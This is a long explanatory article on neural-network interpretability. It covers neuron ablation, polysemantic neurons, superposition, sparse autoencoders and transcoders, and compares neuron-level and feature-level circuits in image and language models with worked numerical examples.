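These were striking examples, but more than half of the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class when removed. The more selective a neuron was, the larger its worst fall tended to be. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that selectivity doesn't predict a large fall in overall accuracy, so the two sets of results are consistent.

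Among 365 classes, some will show large drops in accuracy by chance, so the researchers also removed random directions for comparison. They did this by rotating the layer, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. The worst drops were smaller than those from removing neurons. This supports the rotation result of Network Dissection without relying on human judgement or a list of concepts. The difference in overall accuracy between removing neurons and removing random directions was very small.

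*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some neurons matter for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on scenes. They tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from other places, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

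| Neurons kept, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important neurons respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which helps explain why removing them lowers accuracy. The researchers chose the neurons using training images and measured the damage on other images, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the images used to choose them. The pattern held across all 365 classes. On average, removing the 20 most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

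Neurons that were important to many classes also matched labelled concepts better than those important to one class or none. This helps explain why class selectivity was such a poor guide. A snow detector is easy to interpret and useful for many kinds of scene, so it needn't be selective for any one of them.

Removing neurons from a trained network can't show whether the network had to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also point out that several neurons may do the same job, so removing one can have little effect even when the job is essential. The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel are an example.

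Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that either penalised or rewarded selectivity for classes. In ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 with no clear change from the original accuracy. Even a small reward for selectivity reduced accuracy, and a large one cut it to about 25%.

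The researchers also searched for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These too became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network hadn't simply moved its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. A classifier can therefore work well without neurons that strongly prefer one class. But the penalty didn't target neurons that respond to beds, snow or curves, and a network might still need those.

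## Why does one neuron respond to unrelated things?

Neuron 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e (4e:55) responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* presented it in 2017 as a reason to doubt that neurons are the right units for understanding a network. According to the paper's appendix, neurons that respond to several unrelated things start to appear one layer earlier, in mixed4d.

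Feature visualization, which optimizes images to activate a neuron, suggests that 4e:55 responds to cats and cars separately rather than to the two side-by-side round shapes that a cat's face and the front of a car share. A single optimized image could show just one of the neuron's meanings, so the researchers optimized several at once and penalized them for resembling one another. The results show cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues point out that the images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Whiskers and legs would do nothing to activate a detector of paired round shapes.

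The penalty can also force details into the images, such as stray eyes, that aren't needed to activate the neuron. So a meaning that appears only in optimized images is doubtful until someone finds photographs of the same thing that activate the neuron.

A neuron can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. One neuron in layer mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball, and the dog-head circuit ends in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. A short description covers what each of these neurons responds to, but there is no such description for a neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs.

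### A broad concept or a list?

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for such descriptions across a whole layer. They extended Network Dissection, which labels each neuron with the one concept that best overlaps its strongest activations. Their version can join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It starts with the ten best single concepts, adds one concept to each, keeps the ten best results and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts.

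Suppose baseball fields and tennis courts each cover 1,000 pixels in the collection, and a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, 300 of them on baseball fields and 300 on tennis courts. The label "baseball field" has an overlap score of 300 / 1,700, or about 0.18, while the formula "baseball field OR tennis court" has a score of 600 / 2,400, or 0.25.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Network Dissection had labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula scores 0.17 and includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, but excludes football fields. The neuron therefore seems to detect sports fields in general.

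However, a higher score doesn't show whether a neuron responds to one broad concept or a list of unrelated things. In the made-up example, the score would rise by the same amount if the neuron responded to lamps instead of tennis courts. Someone has to read the formula and judge whether its parts belong together. Mu and Andreas did this for 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and the other 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things.

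Of the 88 neurons, 28 have formulas that look like lists of unrelated things. One formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the neuron turned out to detect vertical rails, which were not labelled in the images. Someone judging by the words alone would have counted these 28 neurons as polysemantic too, raising the share from 31% to 53%. The true share is uncertain in both directions, since someone looking hard for a common thread can also find one that isn't there. Even the ten-concept formulas overlap poorly with the activations, so they leave much of each neuron's behaviour unexplained.

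A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs because they help the network make the same prediction. Mu and Andreas studied a second network, which predicts whether one sentence contradicts another. One of its neurons responds when the second sentence mentions eating, sitting or sleeping. These activities have little in common, but in the training data, words for them often appear in sentences that contradict the first one. Someone who looked only at the inputs could easily mistake the neuron for a polysemantic one.

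### Why one weight can stand for 25 connections

When two connected neurons have five meanings each, all 25 connections between those meanings share one weight. The weight can't be positive from cars to trucks and negative from cats to trucks, so other neurons have to produce that difference.

Here are three made-up neurons with two meanings each, and the total that they give a neuron in the next layer:

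```
         A    B    C    A + B - C
cat      1    0    1        0
car      1    1    0        2
dog      0    1    1        0
```

The neuron in the next layer responds only to cars. A responds to cats and has a weight of 1 into this neuron, but cats don't activate it because C cancels A's contribution. Someone who read only the weight from A would wrongly conclude that they do. The three weights make sense only together, and a neuron in a real network may have hundreds of polysemantic inputs.

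### Cars among the dog detectors

Olah and colleagues found a place in InceptionV1 where separate features become mixed. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect other things, in particular dogs, instead of keeping a pure car detector.

The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so difficulty telling them apart can't explain why one neuron responds to both. Olah and colleagues suggested that the mixing saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image, a later layer can still distinguish them. They called this superposition, a term that now usually means representing more features than a layer has dimensions. The car circuit fits that idea, but confirming it would require counting the features in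 the layer.

### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, fit three colours into it by placing their directions 120° apart:

```
           axis 1    axis 2
red          1         0
green      -0.5       0.87
blue       -0.5      -0.87
```

The layer stores a mixture by multiplying each colour's direction by the amount of that colour and adding the results. A later layer reads back one colour by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that colour's direction and adding the products.

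```
active           stored         read back          after ReLU
red              (1, 0)         1, -0.5, -0.5      1, 0, 0
red and green    (0.5, 0.87)    0.5, 0.5, -1       0.5, 0.5, 0
all three        (0, 0)         0, 0, 0            0, 0, 0
```

When only red is active, the readout recovers it exactly. The two readings of −0.5 are interference caused by the overlap between directions, and ReLU removes them. When red and green are both active, the readout identifies the correct two colours, but at half strength. When all three are active, the stored numbers are the same as when none is, so no readout could distinguish the two cases.

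The arrangement therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that two different colours are both stored as (0.33, 0): a dark red with one third of the full amount of red, and a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. But if at most two of red, green and blue are ever active, every mixture has its own pair of stored numbers, and a better readout than this one could recover the full strengths.

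Neither axis carries a single colour. The first holds the amount of red minus half the green and half the blue, and the second holds 0.87 times the difference between green and blue. Rotating all three directions by 30° changes what the axes carry:

```
           axis 1    axis 2
red         0.87       0.5
green      -0.87       0.5
blue         0        -1
```

Treated as a neuron, the second axis would now seem to respond equally to red and green. Yet the readings are the same as before, because they depend only on the angles between the directions. The axes are arbitrary here because ReLU acts on the three readings and not on the two stored numbers. If ReLU also acted on the stored numbers, the first layout would lose blue, since (−0.5, −0.87) would become (0, 0). Applying a nonlinear function to each axis limits which layouts work, so it can make the axes a privileged basis.

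### When does sharing pay?

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training produces layouts like this. They used made-up data in which every feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the model uses Wᵀ to read the features back along the same directions. Training minimizes the squared errors, weighted by the importance of each feature. Because the researchers made the features themselves, they know what they are.

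In one experiment, the network had five dimensions for 20 features of decreasing importance. A version without ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the other 15. The version with ReLU did the same when all the features were always active. As the features became rarer, it kept more of them by letting their directions overlap, first among the less important features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why sparsity matters. Two features, a and b, have to share one dimension. Each is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer stores h = a − b, and the readout uses ReLU(h) for a and ReLU(−h) for b. Both readings are correct unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². Then h is 0 and both readings are wrong, so the average total error is 2p². If the layer stores only a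 and the readout always reads b as 0, the average error is p. For p = 0.1, sharing gives an error of 0.02 and dropping b gives 0.1. Dropping b is better when p is greater than one half.

This balance also depends on the relative importance of a and b. If errors in b count only a tenth as much as errors in a, dropping b gives a loss of 0.1p, and sharing gives a loss of 1.1p².

| How often each feature is active | Cost of dropping b | Cost of sharing | Better choice |
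|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 0.005 | 0.00275 | Sharing |
| 20% of the time | 0.02 | 0.044 | Dropping b |

Elhage and colleagues found that a feature in their trained networks could be absent, share dimensions with other features or have a dimension to itself. As they varied sparsity and importance, features switched abruptly between these outcomes. The nonlinear function was essential for sharing dimensions. In the example with a and b, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

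Features that are equally important and equally rare often form regular shapes. Three features in two dimensions do best as an equilateral triangle, like the colours. Five features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, so one active feature gives readings of 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes only the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 also removes the two readings of 0.31, but it lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69, which the network can correct by making the directions longer. When the researchers made one of the five features much rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two pairs of opposite directions. The researchers thought these regular shapes might be partly specific to their small model.

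The compressed numbers in this model have no ReLU of their own, so they aren't neurons in the full sense. Shi and colleagues describe a later experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 ReLU neurons had to apply ReLU to 100 separate input features. When trained on squared errors, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. It handled all 100 when trained on the fourth power of the errors, though its outputs were about a fifth too weak on average. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

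The change in the training objective matters because higher powers penalize one large error much more than several small ones. Two errors of 0.5 add half as much to the loss as one error of 1 when errors are squared, but only an eighth as much when they are raised to the fourth power. Dropping a feature completely therefore carries a large penalty.

To check that the shared neurons worked as a code, the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activations onto the neurons used by another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output moved to the second feature. Neurons with ten or more meanings can therefore be parts of an orderly system. But a shortage of neurons wasn't enough to produce such neurons, since the same network trained with squared error learned only half the features.

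### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several things even when the layer has room for every feature. Suppose two features, a and b, lie at right angles in a layer with two dimensions, but at 45° to its axes:

```
axis 1 = 0.71a + 0.71b
axis 2 = 0.71a - 0.71b
```

Both axes respond to both features, so both look polysemantic, but the features don't interfere. Adding the two values and multiplying by 0.71 gives a, and subtracting instead of adding gives b (apart from rounding). Rotating the axes would give each feature its own axis. In superposition, no rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes.

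Mixed axes like these are expected where no nonlinear function acts on each number separately, as in the residual stream. The several meanings of BERT's neuron 221 may therefore have nothing to do with a shortage of dimensions. In layers where ReLU acts on each neuron, there must be another reason that features don't line up with neurons.

One possible cause is chance at the start of training. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random initial weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones. Extra neurons make this overlap rarer but don't rule it out. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 neurons,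 about five pairs would share a neuron on average, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused.

The calculation itself may also call for mixtures. A ReLU network has no direct way to multiply two inputs, but it can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and approximate the two squares with several neurons each. Some of these neurons will respond to x + y, so they are active when either input is large. A person who thinks of x and y as the natural features will see neurons with two meanings, although the layer represents only two quantities.

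All of this assumes that each feature corresponds to one direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard that assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite several counterexamples, including features spread over more than one subspace. Suppose a layer stores the months as twelve points around a circle. The same activations show superposition if each month counts as a feature, because twelve features then share two dimensions, but not if the time of year counts as a single two-dimensional feature.

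Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron. But the other explanations show that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so finding them isn't enough to establish it. That requires showing that a readout can recover more features than the layer has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders often find more features than dimensions, but Barez and colleagues warn that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. They conclude that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

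According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network. Some indirect evidence suggests that crowding matters. Shi and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into a larger number of sparser ones without changing the number of non-zero weights. On logic tasks, this made the neurons less polysemantic and the networks more accurate. The accuracy gains were largest where each neuron had to represent the most features.

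### How many features can a layer hold?

The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the total number of features rarely limits a layer. The number active at once matters much more, because each active feature interferes with the readings of every feature whose direction overlaps its own.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many active features the ReLU readout can identify when each feature is either on or off. In one of their examples, 50 features are arranged in 25 dimensions so that every pair overlaps by either 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are active, an inactive feature's reading is at most 3/7, which occurs when all three overlap it positively. An active feature's reading is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, which occurs when the other two overlap it negatively. Any threshold between 3/7 and 5/7 therefore separates active features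 from inactive ones.

With four active features, an inactive feature's value can reach 4/7 and an active feature's value can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7. No threshold can then separate every combination correctly, so one is guaranteed to work only with up to three active features. These values come from the worst combinations, though, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show a combination of six active features that a threshold identifies correctly.

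The gap between the worst and typical combinations of active features grows with the width of the layer. In d dimensions, well-spread directions overlap by roughly 1/√d. In the worst case, k active features produce interference of about k/√d, which stays below 1 only if k is less than about √d. In a random combination, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, so the total grows only with √k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the readout then identifies the active features with high probability for k up to the order of d/log n, where n is the total number of features. Making the layer four times as wide doubles the number of active features it can handle in the worst case but quadruples it in the typical case.

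The required width also depends on the readout. The table gives the width that is enough for k active features out of n, leaving out constant factors. The two ReLU rows restate the theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, and the other two rows come from a comparison of readouts by Shi and colleagues:

| Readout | What it recovers | Width that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One linear readout | The strengths of any k active features, approximately | k² log n |
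| ReLU readout, random directions | Which features are active, for any k of them | k² log n |
| ReLU readout, well-spread directions | Which features are active, in almost all random combinations | k log n |
| Search for the sparsest explanation | The exact strengths of any k active features | k log(n/k) |

For linear readouts, Garg and colleagues (2026) proved that a width of nearly k² is also necessary, at least when k is no larger than about log n. The method in the last row requires a separate search for each input, which takes much more computation than an ordinary neuron's single weighted sum and ReLU.

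Computing new features takes more neurons than storing existing ones. For example, a layer might have to combine "red" and "car" into a feature that is active only when both are. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that if a network of width m with a fixed number of layers can be set up to compute any chosen list of such pairs, the list can contain at most about m²/log m pairs, while a layer of the same width can store exponentially many features. The limit arises because the weights have to specify the whole list, and each layer has only about m² weights, each holding a limited number of bits. It doesn't apply to a network built for one particular list, because that list may have a pattern that takes fewer weights to express.

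These theorems describe what well-chosen weights can achieve, but training may not find such weights. They also concern a readout designed for known directions, whereas someone inspecting a trained network has only its activations and weights and must find the directions first. Shi and colleagues stress that this is a separate problem, because different sets of directions can account for the same activations equally well.

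## Are learned features easier to interpret than neurons?

Researchers usually look for the directions of a layer's features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the layer's activations from a few active features in a long list. These learned features score better than neurons on standard tests of how easy they are to describe. But in language models, one 2026 study found that neurons account for a behaviour about as compactly as learned features do, and another found that many of the most active learned features are near copies of single neurons.

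### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. For a list of activations x, their autoencoder first computes an activation for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the original list as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

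Here eᵢ is the feature's list of input weights, dᵢ is its direction in the layer, and bᵢ and c are biases. The first formula is the same as for an ordinary neuron with ReLU. What makes a learned feature different is its training, which minimizes the average over many inputs of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes active features, with a strength, λ, that the researchers choose. It includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions to match.

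The three colours stored in two dimensions show what the penalty does. Suppose λ is 0.1 and only one colour is active at a time. One autoencoder has a feature for each colour's direction, and another has a feature for each end of the two axes. Both can rebuild every input exactly, so they differ only in the penalty:

```
active    stored            colour features    axis features
red       (1, 0)            0.1 × 1 = 0.1      0.1 × 1 = 0.1
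green     (-0.5, 0.87)      0.1 × 1 = 0.1      0.1 × (0.5 + 0.87) = 0.137
blue      (-0.5, -0.87)     0.1 × 1 = 0.1      0.1 × (0.5 + 0.87) = 0.137
```

Training therefore favours the colour directions, even without colour labels. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. It does not measure whether people can understand those features, though researchers hope they can.

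Some autoencoders limit the number of active features in other ways. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero.

A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. It therefore approximates the block's computation, while an autoencoder describes the activations at one place. In a transcoder, eᵢ shows what activates a feature and dᵢ shows what the feature adds to the residual stream. An MLP neuron also has input weights and an output vector, so the block itself is a kind of transcoder, with fewer units and no penalty for activating many of them at once. Its neurons can therefore be compared directly with a transcoder's features.

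### Curve detectors between the neurons

The ten curve-detector neurons in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b leave gaps between their preferred orientations. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders on five of the network's early layers, giving each autoencoder two to eight times as many features as its layer had neurons. Gorton drew curves at many orientations and radii and measured how strongly the mixed3b features responded. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps.

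Neuron 359 in the same layer responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split most of its activity among three features, two of which respond to a single curve each, while the third still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features increased. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that how the autoencoder divides a neuron depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

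The autoencoder also separated other neurons' responses into distinct features. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated a general boundary detector from one for fur at the same orientation. Neuron 44 in an earlier layer, which the Circuits researchers couldn't categorise, contributes to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and stripes. Gorton checked photographs from ten levels of activation rather than only the strongest, which makes it less likely that the features look coherent only at their peak activation.

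Gorton picked out these examples and doesn't claim to have shown systematically that they are typical. The same is true of the examples in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, which reports features for animals in certain poses and for particular dog breeds in later layers. Gorton had also trained the mixed3b autoencoder on only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one with 5×5 filters. In a later experiment on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, so an autoencoder trained on one branch misses some features.

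### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues compared random samples. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

The researchers examined 50 random features and 50 random neurons and found the neurons much harder to interpret because they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use the descriptions to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features.

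The features might still have been copies of neurons in earlier layers, so the researchers compared a random subset of the features with every neuron in those layers. For 82% of the features in the subset, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

They also tested whether the model uses the features as their descriptions suggest. Almost all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even in photographs, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. When they fixed this feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows how the feature can affect the output at an extreme value, but its effect at ordinary strength may differ.

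At weaker activations, the same feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks. Many learned features similarly become less specific as their activations weaken. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted features into five groups by how accurately a test could predict their activations. Accuracy stayed high across all activation strengths only in the best group, and it dropped more sharply in the others as activations weakened. Describing a unit by the examples that activate it most strongly is therefore risky for learned features as well as for neurons.

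### What autoencoders miss and distort

The features never account for everything in a layer. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the activations reconstructed from the features captured at least 65% of the variance of the originals. A computation could depend on the unexplained part, and someone who studied only the features would miss it. Adding features doesn't necessarily fix this, since many of them may never be used. In the largest of the three autoencoders, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

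The training objective can also divide concepts differently than a person would. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens.

Feature splitting divides one concept among several features. For example, "striped belly" may become one feature for stripes and another for the belly region, and neither matches the label well by itself.

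In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature responds to them instead. This can lower the autoencoder's penalty. Suppose a layer stores "animal" as (1, 0) and the further information that the animal is a dog as (0, 1), so a photograph of a dog gives (1, 1). Rebuilding this from two features gives a penalty of 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. A single dog feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it with an activation of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 0.141. The "animal" feature then doesn't respond to dogs, and a person who saw only its top examples would probably not notice.

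In feature composition, two concepts that often occur together merge into one feature. Red and green together are stored as (0.5, 0.87). Reconstructing this point from the separate red and green features gives a loss of 0.2, while using a fourth feature that points straight at it gives a loss of 0.1. If the two colours often appear together, adding a "red and green" feature can therefore lower the training loss, even though the network stores the colours separately.

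Features also differ between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The two transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as recurring if the other transcoder had one with similar input weights and a similar direction, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

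When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 30% of them (9,800) recurred. With 1 million features, only about 2% (22,000) recurred, though these were active more often than the rest and accounted for about 14% of all activations. JumpReLU transcoders were more consistent. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, compared with 21,000 for a TopK transcoder of the same size.

A feature that appears in only one run may still describe something real. If the network stores a continuous quantity such as orientation, two transcoders could divide it at different angles and both be accurate. But without evidence of this, it is unclear whether the feature comes from the network or from the method. Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the network and don't change between analyses.

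### Subject-verb agreement with neurons

Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had underestimated neurons by measuring them in the wrong place. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which should give "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars". They used 300 such pairs for each of four sentence patterns to find the units that matter for agreement, and 40 other pairs to test them.

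The test keeps a chosen set of units, called the circuit, and fixes all other units of the same kind at their average activations. If m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

where "with nothing" means that every unit is at its average. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with nothing and 4.6 with only the circuit. The faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. The researchers also fixed the circuit at its averages and kept everything else. If m then fell to 1.2, the rest of the model would account for 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 of the behaviour. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

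Earlier comparisons often treated the numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead measured each neuron's activation before the block multiplies it by the neuron's output vector. At similar faithfulness, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

A made-up block with four outputs shows how the measuring point can matter so much:

```
activation of one neuron     5
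its output vector            (0.6, -0.2, 0.4, 0.8)
what it adds                 (3, -1, 2, 4)
```

If a single neuron performs a computation and affects four outputs, a circuit built from activations needs one element, while a circuit built from outputs needs four. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP block has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 outputs, and a single neuron can affect all of the outputs. Other neurons add to the same outputs, so keeping those outputs to preserve one neuron's contribution also keeps parts of the others' contributions. Arora and colleagues give the related explanation that activations have a privileged basis, unlike outputs.

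Even so, learned features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The rest of the gap came from the method for choosing units. Testing every possible circuit is impractical, so researchers estimate each unit's importance from gradients and keep the units with the highest scores. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other, and averages the gradients at those steps. This takes many calculations and can be noisy in deep networks.

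Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, a method that needs one gradient calculation. It temporarily treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant that gives the right output for the current input. For example, the smooth function in Llama's neurons turns 2 into 1.76, so RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.88. The function's true slope at that point is about 1.09, so using the slope would attribute 2 × 1.09 = 2.18 to the input, which is more than the whole output.

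Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two sums. If the sums are 3 and 4, the product is 12. Multiplying each sum by its gradient gives 3 × 4 and 4 × 3, which total 24, twice the product, so RelP halves the result. The researchers used these approximations only to choose the units, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features. Activations also outperformed outputs in two Gemma 2 models, where neurons again came close to learned features. For this task, much of the apparent advantage of learned features came from a weak comparison.

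A small circuit can still be hard to read. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 is among the most important for sentences like the one about secretaries. Arora and colleagues found that its strongest negative activations were on plural subjects such as "they". Its automatic description mentions only "direct references to objects or concepts", from which a reader would learn little about grammar. Some neurons also have different meanings at the two ends of their range. One in layer 30 is strongly positive on the English "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

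The researchers then studied a task with more steps, in which the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or reversing the activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that matched the labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name capitals of other states. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of the set's 50 questions.

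These interventions are good evidence that some neurons have a definite role. But the 23 neurons were selected from the 257, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Neurons inside transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski instead asked what transcoders had learned. They first had to decide what counts as one neuron's direction. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, and its activation is roughly g × u when g is large and positive. With g = 4 and u = 4, the activation is about 16, and with g = 4 and u = −4, it is about −16. Different inputs produce these two results because the positive activation responds to the sum of the neuron's two lists of input weights, and the negative activation responds to their difference. The researchers therefore counted each neuron as two units, one for positive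 and one for negative activations.

They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input weights and its direction both closely match those of one such unit. The table covers eight of the 13 transcoders they examined and uses a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. "Early" and "late" refer to the first and second halves of each model's layers.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of all features, late layers | Share of active features, early layers | Share of active features, late layers |
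|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Across all 13 models, the late-layer share of active features ranged from 14% to 59%, with a median of 51%. It was higher than the early-layer share in every model except Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. The figures depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the shares were between about 58% and 83% in a single layer two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model.

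This only appears to contradict the result from Claude 3 Sonnet, where most features had no similar neuron. Templeton and colleagues sampled features at random, so a feature active once in a million tokens counted as much as one active all the time. In the Gemma transcoders, too, the great majority of features match no neuron, and those that do are on average more than ten times as active as the rest. The two studies also examined different parts of the model, since an autoencoder on the residual stream describes the combined output of many layers, while a transcoder describes a single MLP block.

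A transcoder feature that matches a neuron doesn't reproduce all of the neuron's activity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical matching feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested which features match the computation in the original block. For a given token, they calculated how much a small change in each input changes each output, both in the block and in the transcoder. The similarity between the two sets of numbers was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Using the neuron features alone gave the same 0.3, while using all the other features gave about 0.05. The other features therefore help to rebuild the block's output but capture little of how that output responds to small changes in the input. The test doesn't cover larger changes, such as removing a feature.

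The evidence on training runs is more mixed. In most of the TopK transcoders, more than half of the recurring features were neuron features. But the JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 recurring features and only about 13,000 neuron features, so at most a fifth of the recurring features were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the others are. They may well be real features that no single neuron represents, so the claim that only neuron features are stable holds for TopK transcoders but not for transcoders in general.

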